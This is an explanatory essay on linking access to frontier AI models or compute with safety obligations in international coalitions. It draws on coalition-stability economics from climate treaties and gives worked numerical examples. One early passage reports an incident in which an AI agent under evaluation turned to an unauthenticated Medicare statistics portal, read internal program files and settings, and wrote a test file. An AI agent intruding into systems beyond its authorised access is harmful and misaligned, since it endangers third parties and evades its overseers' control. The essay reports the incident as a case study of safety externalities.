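# Linking exclusive access to AI with safety obligations in international coalitions

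## What is issue linkage, and why might an AI safety agreement need it?

Issue linkage is a negotiating method in which states make cooperation on one issue a condition for receiving the benefits of another. A country gains access to a technology, a market or a research programme by accepting a burden it would otherwise have left to others. Economists developed much of the theory in the 1990s for environmental treaties, where the burden was cutting pollution. Applied to artificial intelligence, issue linkage would mean that states with the most advanced chips or the strongest AI models share them only with countries that accept safety obligations.

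In such a bargain, member states accept safety duties in return for access to frontier models or compute. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time; an Australian government advisory, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, uses much the same definition. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI models. A safety duty is an obligation such as testing, security, incident reporting, inspection or a limit on development.

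Governments may need a reward for contributing to safety because part of safety is a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did not help to provide it. Clean air is the usual example. Public goods invite free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving others to provide it. Even a government that values safety highly may be tempted to free-ride, because it will get most of the benefit whether or not it contributes. A club good, by contrast, is a benefit that members can keep from non-members, such as a private library's books.

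### The Australian portal incident

In June 2026 an American company's safety practices affected an Australian agency. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had assigned an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) to research public spending on medicine. The task was part of an internal evaluation of the model's capabilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, drawing on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. In the early morning of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal's public query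 page passed commands to the server without requiring an account or password. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, read parts of internal program files and settings and wrote a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the direct implications as minor, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported. The slow disclosure looks worse. OpenAI noticed the episode only in August, during a review of past agent runs, and on 10 September it wrote to Services Australia's public inbox for security tip-offs. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that the decision to notify had been up to them, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting,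 create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Closer supervision of the agent would have cost OpenAI money and perhaps slowed its work. The benefit would have gone to an Australian agency that had no part in the test and did not know about it. This benefit is an externality, an effect on somebody outside the decision. The safeguard is also a public good, because an agent that stops when a server refuses it will stop at a Kenyan server as readily as at an Australian one, and neither country has to pay for that. The British government said in September 2026 that AI risks "do not stop at national borders", in a statement carried by Business Standard. The portal incident supports this for a small harm, but it does not show how much of the damage would fall abroad in a severe failure, which is presumably what a treaty would mostly aim to prevent.

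Even without a treaty, a company with customers and regulators to satisfy has its own reasons to provide some of the public good. After the incident, White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer had apologised to members of the Australian parliament and described new internal measures against rogue agents. The free-rider argument implies that developers will provide too little safety, not that they will provide none.

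### Safety spending that needs no treaty

Much AI safety spending mainly benefits whoever pays for it. After reading OpenAI's email, Services Australia's security staff began to check the flaw and harden their systems, which mainly benefited Services Australia itself. The Protective Security Policy Framework advisory likewise tells Australian government bodies to protect themselves against attackers who use frontier AI. The Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) gave organisations similar advice in June 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warns that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and urges leaders to strengthen basic security and reduce their exposure. An organisation that follows this advice is better off whatever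 others do. A coalition that gave out scarce chips in return for this kind of spending would mostly be rewarding countries for protecting themselves, which they already have reason to do.

Some activities have both private and shared benefits. In October 2026, Australian agencies took several government websites offline for urgent patching after international researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language. Installing a patch mostly helps the installer, but finding the flaw helps everyone who uses the language, including governments that have never funded security research.

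Australia's planned AI law also mixes duties that mainly help Australia with duties that help other countries. According to Information Age, a new regulator could penalise companies that breach security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. An incident report that goes only to the Australian government mainly helps Australia, but a check that leads the developer to fix the model itself helps every country where the model runs. States therefore have reason to leave such checks to each other.

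### Ten countries and one agreement

A simple game illustrates what could happen if countries tried to agree on the public part alone. Each of ten identical countries can pay 7 for safety, and each payment gives every country, including the payer, a benefit of 3. (The numbers are illustrative and aren't estimates of actual AI risk.) A country acting alone would spend 7 to get 3, so it keeps its money. If all ten paid, each would spend 7 and receive 30, for a net gain of 23.

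Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, describe the standard two-stage model of such agreements. Each country first decides whether to join. The members then do whatever is best for them jointly, while outsiders act in their own interest. No higher authority can make states join or stay. Carraro (1998), in *Beyond Kyoto*, therefore concluded that countries will adhere to a climate agreement only if it leaves them better off.

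Suppose two countries form a coalition. Each payment of 7 would bring them 3 each, or 6 together, which is less than the payment, so neither pays. In a coalition of three, each payment brings the members 9 together, which is more than 7, so all three pay. Each member then receives 9 from the three payments and nets 2 after paying its own 7, while each of the seven countries outside the coalition receives 9 without paying.

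| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | A member who leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| 6 | 11 | 18 | 15 |
| 9 | 20 | 27 | 24 |
| 10 | 23 | none left | 27 |

A fourth country would stay out of the agreement, because it already gets 9 as an outsider and would be left with only 5 as a member, after receiving 12 and giving up 7. Yet if it joined, the payoff would rise from 2 to 5 for each of the three existing members and from 9 to 12 for each of the six remaining outsiders.

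None of the three will leave. If one did, the other two would stop paying because, as with the pair, a payment would cost them more than it brings. The effort would end, and the payoff of the one that left would fall from 2 to 0.

Economists define stability by these two comparisons. A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving while the others remain (here 2 inside against 0 outside). It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining (9 outside against 5 inside). Let m(k) be what a member gets when the coalition has k members, and o(k) what an outsider gets. Internal stability requires m(k) ≥ o(k−1), and external stability requires o(k) > m(k+1). A stable coalition satisfies both conditions, and in this game only a coalition of three does. If only two countries were members, a third would gain by joining. In a coalition of more than three, a member gains 4 by leaving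 (it saves 7 and loses 3), because the rest still find it worthwhile to carry on.

The ten countries together end up with 69, compared with 230 if all of them paid. The coalition's size is the smallest number of members whose joint gain from one payment covers the cost, so it would still be three in a world of a hundred countries. The coalition is smallest when the cost is low, which is also when universal cooperation would be worth the most. At a higher cost of 20, seven countries would have to sign before paying made sense, and each would net 1.

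Carraro gives a similar published example, in which six countries negotiate over greenhouse gases. Three countries join the coalition and get 2 each, while each outsider gets 6. An outsider that joined as a fourth member would get only 4.5. Members have less reason to stay in this example, because if one left, the other two would keep up some effort and the leaver would still get 2. Carraro assumes that a country indifferent between the two chooses membership.

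Carraro and Siniscalco classify such games as versions of chicken. Some players cooperate, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, but each would prefer that others do it. Ten countries could form 120 different groups of three, and the model does not determine which group would cooperate.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The most consequential assumption is probably that there is only one agreement to sign. If countries could sign others, three of the seven outsiders could form a second coalition, pay, and raise their payoffs from 9 to 11. Three more could then do the same, leaving nine of the ten countries paying in three separate trios. Each member would get 20, and the last free-rider would get 27. Carraro and Siniscalco report this pattern as one possible outcome when defectors can make their own agreements, and Carraro regarded several regional climate agreements as the best that far-sighted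 countries could expect. Multiple coalitions are a real alternative to linkage, but they may not work as well for AI. Few states host frontier developers, so a second or third trio might control very little of the danger.

Another assumption is that the remaining members continue the treaty when one leaves. If the treaty dissolved at the first departure, all ten would stay, since each would get 23 by staying and 0 by leaving. Carraro and Siniscalco mention such a unanimity rule as a possible treaty design. But it is hard to believe that the nine remaining members would dissolve the treaty, because they would still net 20 each by continuing. Foresight helps somewhat, because a member of a coalition of six may expect its exit to start a run of departures that ends at the stable three. It would then stay, since it gets 11 inside the coalition and would get 9 outside.

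Real countries also differ from one another. One that gained 8 from its own safety spending would pay 7 even without an agreement, and a country that hosts frontier developers might conceivably be in that position. Carraro and Siniscalco say that numerical simulations with unequal countries largely confirm the results for equal ones, but those simulations were of environmental agreements. Outsiders in the ten-country game are also harmless, whereas in some of Carraro's cases they raise their emissions as members cut theirs, and a small coalition can then lose by cooperating. A limit on AI development would seem to carry that risk if outsiders sped up while members slowed down.

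### How linkage differs from a payment and a penalty

The fourth country stays out because it gets 9 from staying out and only 5 from joining. Linkage can close this gap by tying the public good of safety, which everyone enjoys, to a club good, which only members get. If the club good is worth more than 4 to a country, joining becomes the better choice. Carraro and Siniscalco give the example of technological cooperation, whose benefits stay largely among the signatories as long as few innovations spill over to outsiders. In an AI agreement, the club good would be access to frontier models or to compute. Neither source claims that every country would join, and Carraro thought an agreement of all countries unlikely even with linkage and transfers.

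A cash transfer could close the same gap. The three members could pay the fourth a little over 4 to join. They would gain 9 between them from its joining, so even after the payment each member's payoff would rise from 2 to about 3.7. But each founder would then do better by leaving, because the other three, including the newcomer, would still find it worth paying for safety, and the departing founder would get 9. This is why Carraro and Siniscalco say that countries which offer transfers must already be committed to cooperation. Transfers give outsiders a reason to join but don't give founders a reason to stay, whereas a founder that leaves a linked agreement loses the exclusive benefit.

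A penalty, such as a tariff on outsiders' exports, makes staying out worse without making membership better. A loss of more than 4 would also change the fourth country's decision. But someone has to impose the penalty, and Carraro and Siniscalco point out that some members may lose by doing so. In that case, outsiders have reason to doubt the threat. Linkage has a milder form of this problem, since a state that withholds chips also loses the sale. The distinction between linkage and a penalty depends on what access a country already has. A government whose companies have bought advanced chips freely for years will see a new safety condition on the next shipment as a penalty.

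## How does research shared only among members hold an environmental agreement together?

Research was among the first exclusive benefits that economists tried to attach to an environmental treaty. Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, considered linking an agreement to cut pollution, which falls apart because of free-riding, with an agreement to share research and development. The research agreement is stable on its own because a country that left would lose access to the other members' results. If countries must join both agreements or neither, the prospect of losing that access can keep them in the pollution agreement.

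### The model step by step

The model has one polluting firm in each country, and all the firms sell in a world market with so few sellers that one firm's costs affect the others' profits. El-Sayed and Rubio (2013), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change*, describe the order of moves in the 1997 version. Governments first decide whether to join. Member governments then jointly set an emission target for their firms and make them share research at a fixed rate, while each outside government acts alone. Finally, each firm chooses its research spending and output, considering only its own profit.

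Let x be a firm's own research and y the research it can use. For a member's firm, y = x + sX, where X is the total research of the other members' firms and s is the share of it that reaches this firm. For an outside firm, s is zero, so y = x. Suppose there are four members with one firm each, every firm does 10 units of research, and s is one half. Each member's firm can then use 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 units, while an outside firm that also does 10 units can use only 10.

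The additional research lowers a member firm's emissions per unit of output, so the firm can meet its target more cheaply. It also lowers the firm's production costs, which gives it an advantage over outside rivals. A country that leaves the coalition of four escapes the joint target and still enjoys most of the cleaner environment, but its firm then has 10 units of research and competes against three firms that have 20 each. The country stays if this disadvantage would cost it more than it would save on pollution control.

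Carraro and Siniscalco assume that outsiders get none of the benefits of members' research. Governments can use patents and joint ventures to keep research inside a group, but Rubio (2015), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, considers some spread to outsiders inevitable. He also points out that the original result is limited, because Carraro and Siniscalco give a numerical example in which all countries join and none wants to leave, but do not calculate how much better off the countries are. The example shows that full membership is possible for some values, but not how common those values are or whether the resulting treaty achieves much.

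The advantage also fades as the coalition grows. In their 1997 survey, Carraro and Siniscalco explain that a firm gains less from efficient technology once most of its rivals have it too, and that each new research partner adds less than the one before. Members may therefore want to stop admitting others while outsiders still want to join, which is one way linkage can shrink a club.

Katsoulacos made the same link between research and the environment in a chapter of *International Environmental Negotiations* (1997), edited by Carraro. He added information asymmetries, where one party knows something that another does not. The bargain depends on facts that are easy to hide. A government could overstate what pollution control costs it, and a firm could use its partners' results while withholding its own best work.

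### How large must the benefit be?

The ten-country game from the previous section can show how valuable an exclusive benefit has to be, although it leaves out firms and laboratories. Each country in that game can pay 7 for safety, and each payment brings every country 3. Suppose members also get something outsiders lack, such as access to frontier models. The access premium, p, is the value of what a member can use minus the value of what an outsider can obtain without joining.

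Without a premium, a member of any coalition larger than three gains 4 by leaving, which is the cost of the duty (7) minus the member's own benefit from carrying it out (3). With a premium p, the member stays if p ≥ 4. This condition does not depend on the size of the coalition, so a premium large enough to keep a fourth member would also keep a tenth.

With a premium of 5, the fourth country gets 10 by joining and 9 by staying out. Joining remains the better choice at every later step, and once all ten are in, each gets 28, while a country that left would get 27. Together, the ten countries get 280, compared with 69 without linkage. Access accounts for only 50 of the increase, and the other 161 comes from the seven additional countries paying for safety. A modest benefit can therefore support a much larger gain, provided that the benefit costs little to supply. Research results and access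 to a model come closer to meeting this condition than chips do, since a chip that goes to one member is not available to another.

Leakage reduces the premium. If outsiders obtain a share L of a benefit worth 5, the premium is 5(1 − L). Countries stay if this is at least 4, so leakage can be no more than 20%. At 25%, a country that left the coalition of ten would get 27 from the others' safety payments and 1.25 from leaked access, for a total of 28.25, compared with 28 if it stayed. Countries would leave until only the stable coalition of three remained.

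A more valuable benefit can survive more leakage. For a benefit worth b, the limit is 1 − 4/b.

| Value of the exclusive benefit | Highest leakage at which all ten stay |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 16 | 75% |
| 40 | 90% |

The 20% figure therefore applies only to this example, not to AI, where leakage depends largely on how good the freely available models are. The sudden drop from ten members to three is also artificial. It happens because all ten countries are identical and so have the same threshold for leaving. Real countries value access differently, and those with the least use for it would presumably leave first.

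Under this condition, a heavier duty also requires a larger premium. If the safety payment were 12 instead of 7, members would need a premium of 9 to stay. A coalition that keeps raising its demands can therefore lose members even if its exclusive benefit does not shrink.

### What happens when outsiders can use some of the research

This is roughly what happens in El-Sayed and Rubio's model. They assume that members pool all their research and that outsiders absorb a fraction of it. Members agree only on research, choosing the spending that minimises their combined costs, and every country then decides its own emissions. Damage rises in proportion to global emissions, while the cost of research rises with the square of the amount, so doubling a country's research quadruples its cost.

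In their model, a stable coalition never has more than six members, however many countries share the problem. With ten countries, its size depends on leakage as follows.

| Share of research that reaches outsiders | Stable coalition |
|---|---|
| up to 5% | six countries |
| 5% to 24% | five |
| 24% to 48% | four |
| above 48% | three |

As in the ten-country game, more countries join when less research leaks to outsiders, but even almost perfect exclusion does not bring everyone in. Members take each other's benefits into account when they decide how much research to do, so each new member increases the amount they all must do. In a numerical example with leakage of 2.5%, each member invests 0.088 in a coalition of two countries, 0.732 in a coalition of six, and 2 if all ten join. An outsider invests 0.024 whatever the others do.

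A country that left the full coalition would cut its research by almost 99% and lose most of its access to the pool of shared research. Global emissions would rise by nearly 9%. The country's total costs would still fall, from 8.987 to 8.680.

El-Sayed and Rubio then consider a lighter agreement, in which members share their results but each decides for itself how much research to do. Every country joins as long as leakage is less than complete. But with ten countries the agreement delivers less than 19% of the largest possible cost saving, and with a hundred countries less than 2%. In the numerical example, each member invests 0.2, a tenth of what it would invest if all ten coordinated their spending.

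In the same example, each country's costs are 9.996 without any cooperation. When six countries coordinate their research and four stay out, average costs across all ten are about 9.81. When all ten join but only share results, costs are also about 9.81. A treaty with full membership can thus do no better than one that four of the ten countries refuse to sign, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much linkage lowers costs.

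The treaty in Carraro and Siniscalco's example may achieve more. Its members also share research without agreeing how much to do, but they accept a joint emission target as well.

### When more members make the duty cheaper

Rubio later found a case in which everyone joins and the gains are large. He kept the previous model's pooling and leakage but assumed that enough research would produce a breakthrough technology that supplies energy without emissions. Once members have that technology, more research would add nothing. Total research spending therefore has an upper limit, and each new member reduces everyone's share of it, whereas in the previous model new members increased each member's obligation.

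Whether the breakthrough is worth paying for depends on how much harm emissions do. Rubio works through an example with ten countries and 5% leakage.

| Damage from each unit of emissions | Stable coalition | Gain if all ten cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | six countries | about 0.2% |
| 0.107 | all ten | 23.2% |
| 0.25 | all ten | 58.8% |

At the middle level of damage, a country that leaves the full coalition invests less in research, 0.077 instead of 0.1. But it is left with a dirty technology, so it produces less energy and suffers harm from its own emissions, and its net benefit falls from 49.90 to 49.01. At the highest level, leaving doesn't save money, because the country wants clean energy enough to invest 0.179 on its own. It still ends up worse off than it was as a member.

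So full cooperation appears where its benefits are greatest, the reverse of the usual finding about environmental treaties. Rubio proves that this holds when damage is high enough and leakage is not too strong, though he describes the model as stylised. The result's relevance to AI depends on the kind of safety obligation. A method for making models safe that researchers need to develop only once would resemble the breakthrough in his model, because members could share a fixed cost. But inspections and limits on development have to continue every year, and adding members would not obviously make them cheaper.

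Breakthrough technologies can help hold an environmental agreement together even without excluding outsiders. In *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009) found that treaties became more stable when the focus was on the research phase. They were responding to a 2006 paper by the economist Scott Barrett, who had concluded that breakthroughs generally could not help. Their result does not support linkage as such, because they treat the new technology as a public good that outsiders can use too.

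Other models suggest that the subject of the shared research matters. In *Research cooperation and international standards in a model of coalition stability*, Lessmann and Edenhofer (2011) compared several kinds of technology agreement. An agreement on research into cutting emissions did less than an alternative to raise participation in the climate treaty and to help the climate. The ten-country game offers a likely explanation. Research that cuts emissions also benefits countries that never joined, so research that makes members' industries more productive adds more to the access premium, provided that members can keep it to themselves. By analogy, access to powerful general AI models would be a better inducement to join a coalition than access to safety research.

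In *Environmental Agreements, Research and Technological Spillovers*, Eichner and Kollenbach model countries that choose their emissions, research and renewable energy capacity over time. In their model, both joint research and technology transfers within the coalition can make it larger. When they fitted the model to data, however, the stable coalition under their "complete" contract was still quite small. El-Sayed and Rubio reviewed several earlier simulations and judged the evidence inconclusive. In some simulations, adding technology to a climate agreement brought in more members, while in others it had little effect.

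### Could shared research have brought the United States back to Kyoto?

*Back to Kyoto?* (Buchner, Carraro and colleagues, 2002) used a simulation to test whether Europe, Japan and Russia could have persuaded the United States to join the Kyoto Protocol by offering it shared research on condition that it met its emission target. The 1997 protocol set targets for industrialised countries, but in March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would not take part. The United States had produced about 32% of those countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, so the treaty could achieve little without it. To meet its target, it would have had to cut emissions by 25–30% in 2010.

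Buchner and colleagues used a model of the world economy and climate with six regions: the United States, Europe, Japan, the former Soviet Union, China and the rest of the world. Each region chooses its investment and research spending. Research raises output and lowers emissions per unit of output. Some knowledge spreads to everyone, and members of a research coalition also absorb an additional share, β (beta), that outsiders don't get. The researchers had no firm estimate of β and tried six values from 0.10 to 1.50.

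Other assumptions were chosen to favour linkage. Europe, Japan and the former Soviet Union would keep their Kyoto targets whatever the United States did. There was no international trade in emission permits, because cheap permits would have made research less necessary and the offer to share it less attractive.

The offer works only if the shared research is valuable enough. The United States would do better to stay out of both agreements at β = 0.33 and to accept both at β = 0.66. The table covers each region's consumption from 1990 to 2050, with later years discounted, at β = 0.66. The figures are percentage changes from the situation in 2002, when the United States was outside Kyoto and the regions did not pool research.

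| Region | United States accepts both | United States shares research but stays out of Kyoto | United States excluded from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.08% | +0.49% | −0.72% |
| Europe | +0.47% | +0.43% | +0.27% |
| Japan | +0.50% | +0.47% or +0.58% | +0.55% |
| Former Soviet Union | +0.05% | +0.04% | +0.02% |

All four regions gain when the United States accepts both agreements. The United States would prefer the research without the target, but it does better by accepting the target than by being excluded. None of the other three regions would gain by leaving the research coalition either. So far, linkage works as Carraro and Siniscalco hoped.

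The weak point of this approach is the threat to stop sharing research. If the United States refused the target anyway, Europe would gain more by continuing to share (+0.43%) than by stopping (+0.27%), as the last two columns show. The former Soviet Union would also do better to continue. An American government that knew this could refuse the target and expect to keep the research. Over the period to 2050, no value of β would make all three partners gain by carrying out the threat. Over the shorter period to 2010, all three would gain at β = 0.66, but not at 1.00 or 1.50. Buchner and colleagues concluded that linking research to climate was unlikely to bring the United States back.

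They argue that because the United States does a great deal of research, its partners have more to lose from exclusion than it does. The premise is plausible, but their own figures do not support the conclusion. At β = 0.66, exclusion lowers consumption by about 1.2% in the United States and about 0.16% in Europe, compared with sharing research outside Kyoto. The threat fails in the model because Europe would lose something by carrying it out and gain nothing once the United States had refused, not because Europe would lose more than the United States.

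The result therefore also depends on the assumption that the parties face the choice only once. A coalition that deals with many countries over many years might accept a loss of 0.16% to show the others that its conditions are serious. But governments under pressure from their own research institutes and companies may find even a small loss hard to defend. In 2002, moreover, one refusal mattered far more than any other.

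There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Japan has two entries in the middle column because the paper prints two different payoffs for the same case. One implies that Japan would carry out the threat, and the other implies that it would not. The payoffs in the exclusion scenario are also erratic. Europe's consumption there rises, falls and rises again as β increases, sometimes by more than the differences on which the conclusion depends, and Buchner and colleagues do not explain why. They do say that they aim to identify mechanisms, not to give precise estimates.

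This mechanism depends on who supplies the exclusive benefit. The three partners proposed to cut off the country that contributed most of the research. For AI the positions would be different, since the United States hosts many of the leading developers and would be doing the excluding. It would lose sales and perhaps goodwill, but it would depend less on the excluded country's knowledge.

Buchner and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the four industrialised regions dropped emissions targets and only shared research. The coalition held together from β = 0.20 upwards, because every region gained by joining and none gained by leaving. But global emissions were about 13% higher in 2010, and nearly 50% higher in 2050, than if Europe, Japan and the former Soviet Union had kept their Kyoto targets. Much of the increase came from dropping the targets, and the rest came from the research,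 which made the economies grow faster than it made them cleaner. An exclusive benefit can thus add to the harm the treaty is meant to reduce, and access to more compute could do the same if members used it to build more dangerous systems. When the regions combined shared research with the targets, global emissions fell below the level that Kyoto required.

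## Can the threat of lost trade do the same work?

Shared research gives members something new, whereas most countries already trade with each other. A coalition can therefore use trade as an inducement mainly by threatening to withdraw some of it. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) borrows a definition of sanctions as the actual or threatened withdrawal of customary trade or financial relationships.

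A threat can create the same incentive as a reward. In the ten-country game (a payment costs 7 and brings every country 3), an exclusive benefit worth 5 made staying in the full coalition worth 1 more than leaving. A loss of 5 for outsiders would do the same, because a country would get 23 by staying and 22 by leaving.

However, members must deliver a reward to every country that joins, so rewards cost them the most when every country joins. A threat of lost trade costs them nothing in that case, because there is no one to punish. If some countries refuse, the members must either carry out the threat or back down.

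### A ban on trade with outsiders

Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, modelled countries that supply a global public good and trade with one another. He found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only once a set number of countries have joined. When this works, countries never impose the sanctions.

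Adding trade to the ten-country game shows why the number of members matters so much. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each country gains 1 from trading with each of the other nine, and that the treaty forbids members to trade with outsiders. A country that joins can then trade only with members, while one that stays out can trade only with other outsiders.

| Other countries already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
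|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 16 | 19 |
| 6 | 20 | 21 |
| 7 | 24 | 23 |
| 9 | 32 | 27 |

If seven countries are already in the coalition, the eighth gets 17 from safety and 7 from trade by joining, compared with 21 and 2 by staying out. So it joins, and the last two countries have even more reason to follow. But the seventh country would rather stay out, so a coalition that grew one country at a time would never reach seven members.

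A small coalition would also struggle to convince anyone that it would enforce the ban. With three members, each would lose 7 in trade from the ban and gain only 2 from cooperating on safety, so they would be better off with no treaty. With nine members, each would lose 1 from the ban and gain 20 from cooperating. Even then, a member would be better off by 1 if it kept trading with the last outsider. It has reason to enforce the ban only if it expects leniency to encourage others to leave. That is plausible, because without a ban each member would gain 4 by leaving.

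A minimum-participation clause solves the problem of going first. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when eight countries have signed. Until then, signatories neither pay for safety nor give up any trade, so signing early does them no harm. The eighth country to sign raises its payoff from 9, its gains from ordinary trade, to 24. The ninth and tenth countries also do better by signing, so no country can lose by signing.

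The number in the clause matters. If it were five, the treaty could take effect and then stay at five members, because a sixth country would get 16 by joining and 19 by staying out. If it were ten, any single country could block the treaty. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, combined a minimum number of ratifications with limits on trade with outsiders.

Barrett was more cautious in his later paper *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), warning that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Differences between countries also complicate trade threats. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (2015), Eichner and Pethig modelled two groups of countries that differed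 in their demand for fuel and the harm they suffered from emissions. The threat of an embargo stabilised a global agreement in some cases, but in others it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a tariff in place of a ban. Each member of his climate club keeps its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, using either a tax or tradable permits. Members also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. If members instead responded to a country's refusal to join by cutting their own emissions less, they would harm themselves as well as that country.

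A tax on the carbon content of imports would miss most emissions, although it might seem fairer than Nordhaus's tariff. Coal-fired power stations, for example, are a major source of American carbon dioxide, yet the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates. Nordhaus wanted the tariff to bring countries into the club, so it did not have to match the carbon in each product.

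He tested the idea in a model with 15 regions: the United States, the European Union, China, India, Russia, Japan, Canada, South Africa, Brazil and six groups of other countries. He combined four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, with eleven tariffs, from 0% to 10%. In all 44 combinations, the target price equalled the assumed worldwide damage from one more ton. The ten-country game counted as stable if no single country could gain by switching sides, but he also required that no group of regions could gain by doing so.

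Nordhaus works through the American decision at a price of $25 and a tariff of 4%, with all the other high-income countries already in the club. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars per year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Benefit from reduced climate damage | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| Total without a tariff | −1.2 | +7.0 |
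| Effect of the tariff | +36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total with the tariff | +35.5 | −8.6 |

Without the tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With it, the country would gain $44.1 billion.

Most of that change comes from the tariffs the United States would charge others. It would gain more than twice as much from these as it would lose from tariffs on its own goods. A large importer can profit from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. But Nordhaus's estimate of this effect looks high. In his model, an extra 1% American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1% and lowers Chinese income by 0.018%. The American economy was larger than China's in 2011, so the United States would gain several times what China lost. Without any gain from charging tariffs, the United States would still do better inside the club, but only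 by $7.4 billion.

Participation depended heavily on both the price and the tariff. These are the main combinations for which Nordhaus's text gives or implies a result:

| Target price per ton | Tariff | Regions in the club, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| any | 0% | none |
| $12.50 | 3% | 15 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | 2.9 on average |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | 3.9 on average |
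| $100 | 10% | fewer than 15 |

The averages are for cases with no stable coalition, where membership kept cycling among groups of similar size. In his conclusion, Nordhaus gives a slightly lower figure, 2%, for the tariff needed for full participation at the two lowest prices. He also ran simulations without a tariff, starting with a coalition of the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol. That coalition collapsed every time.

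Regions with clean industries and a lot of trade were the most willing to join. Canada joined in 88% of all the combinations with a tariff and the European Union in 83%, compared with 63% for China, 53% for India and 45% for South Africa.

### When the duty costs more than the tariff

The club fails at $100 because the cost of membership rises much faster than the target price, while the tariff stays the same. A country acting alone considers only the damage it suffers itself. If it bears a tenth of the worldwide damage, it will choose a carbon price of $2.50 when that damage totals $25, and $10 when it totals $100. Joining the club would therefore raise its carbon price by $22.50 in the first case and by $90 in the second.

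Each additional cut in emissions is also more expensive than the one before. In Nordhaus's simple version of the model, the cost rises with the square of the cut, so a carbon price four times as high leads to cuts four times as large at sixteen times the cost. In the American example, the $8.2 billion loss from joining would rise to about $33 billion at a price of $50 and $131 billion at $100. With the same members in the club, the benefit of joining under a 4% tariff would still be $52.3 billion, because the United States would gain $36.7 billion inside the club and avoid losing $15.6 billion outside it. On these figures, the United States would join at any price up to about $63.

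A heavier obligation also weakens the penalty indirectly, by leading countries to drop out. The remaining members buy a smaller share of any outsider's exports, so their tariff hurts it less. A coalition that demands too much can therefore achieve less than a more modest one. At moderate tariffs, Nordhaus found that the average global carbon price was lower with a target of $100 than with a target of $50.

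Raising the tariff helps only up to a point. *The Effects of Tariffs on Coalition Formation* (Lessmann, Marschinski and Edenhofer, 2009) models nine identical countries that each make a somewhat different product. Its results broadly support Nordhaus's. Without a tariff, the largest stable coalition had three or four members, and a tariff of between 1.5% and 4% was enough to bring in all nine. But above a certain level, the tariff left members worse off, so the threat to impose it was no longer credible.

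That level depends on how easily buyers can replace one country's goods with another's. Lessmann and colleagues measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when goods are more alike. At an elasticity of 20, any tariff below 10% was credible, but at 100 the limit fell to about 2%. A given tariff was also less effective when goods were more alike. A tariff of 1% supported a coalition of six at an elasticity of 1.5, but only four at 40. If the goods were perfect substitutes, the tariff would have no effect, because outsiders could easily do without the members' goods.

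The nine-country model also differs from the example of a trade ban because it uses a tariff. A small coalition loses the most from a ban, which cuts it off from most of its trading partners, but gains the most from a tariff, because it has many outsiders to charge. A ban destroys trade on both sides, but a moderate tariff leaves most of it in place and shifts some of the gains to the members.

### When outsiders retaliate

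Nordhaus assumes that only members impose penalty tariffs, as do Lessmann and colleagues. Nordhaus imagines an amendment to trade law that would authorise the club's tariff and forbid retaliation. He offers the club as an extended example, not as a specific treaty proposal, and warns that linking climate policy to trade could endanger the open trading system.

Hagen and Schneider (2021), in *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions*, let outsiders respond with their own tariffs. Sanctions then made membership less attractive in a small coalition and more attractive in a large one. The ten-country game with trade has the same turning point. A country that joins three others loses its trade with six outsiders, but if it stays out it loses trade with only the three members. If six countries are already in, it loses trade with three countries by joining and six by staying out.

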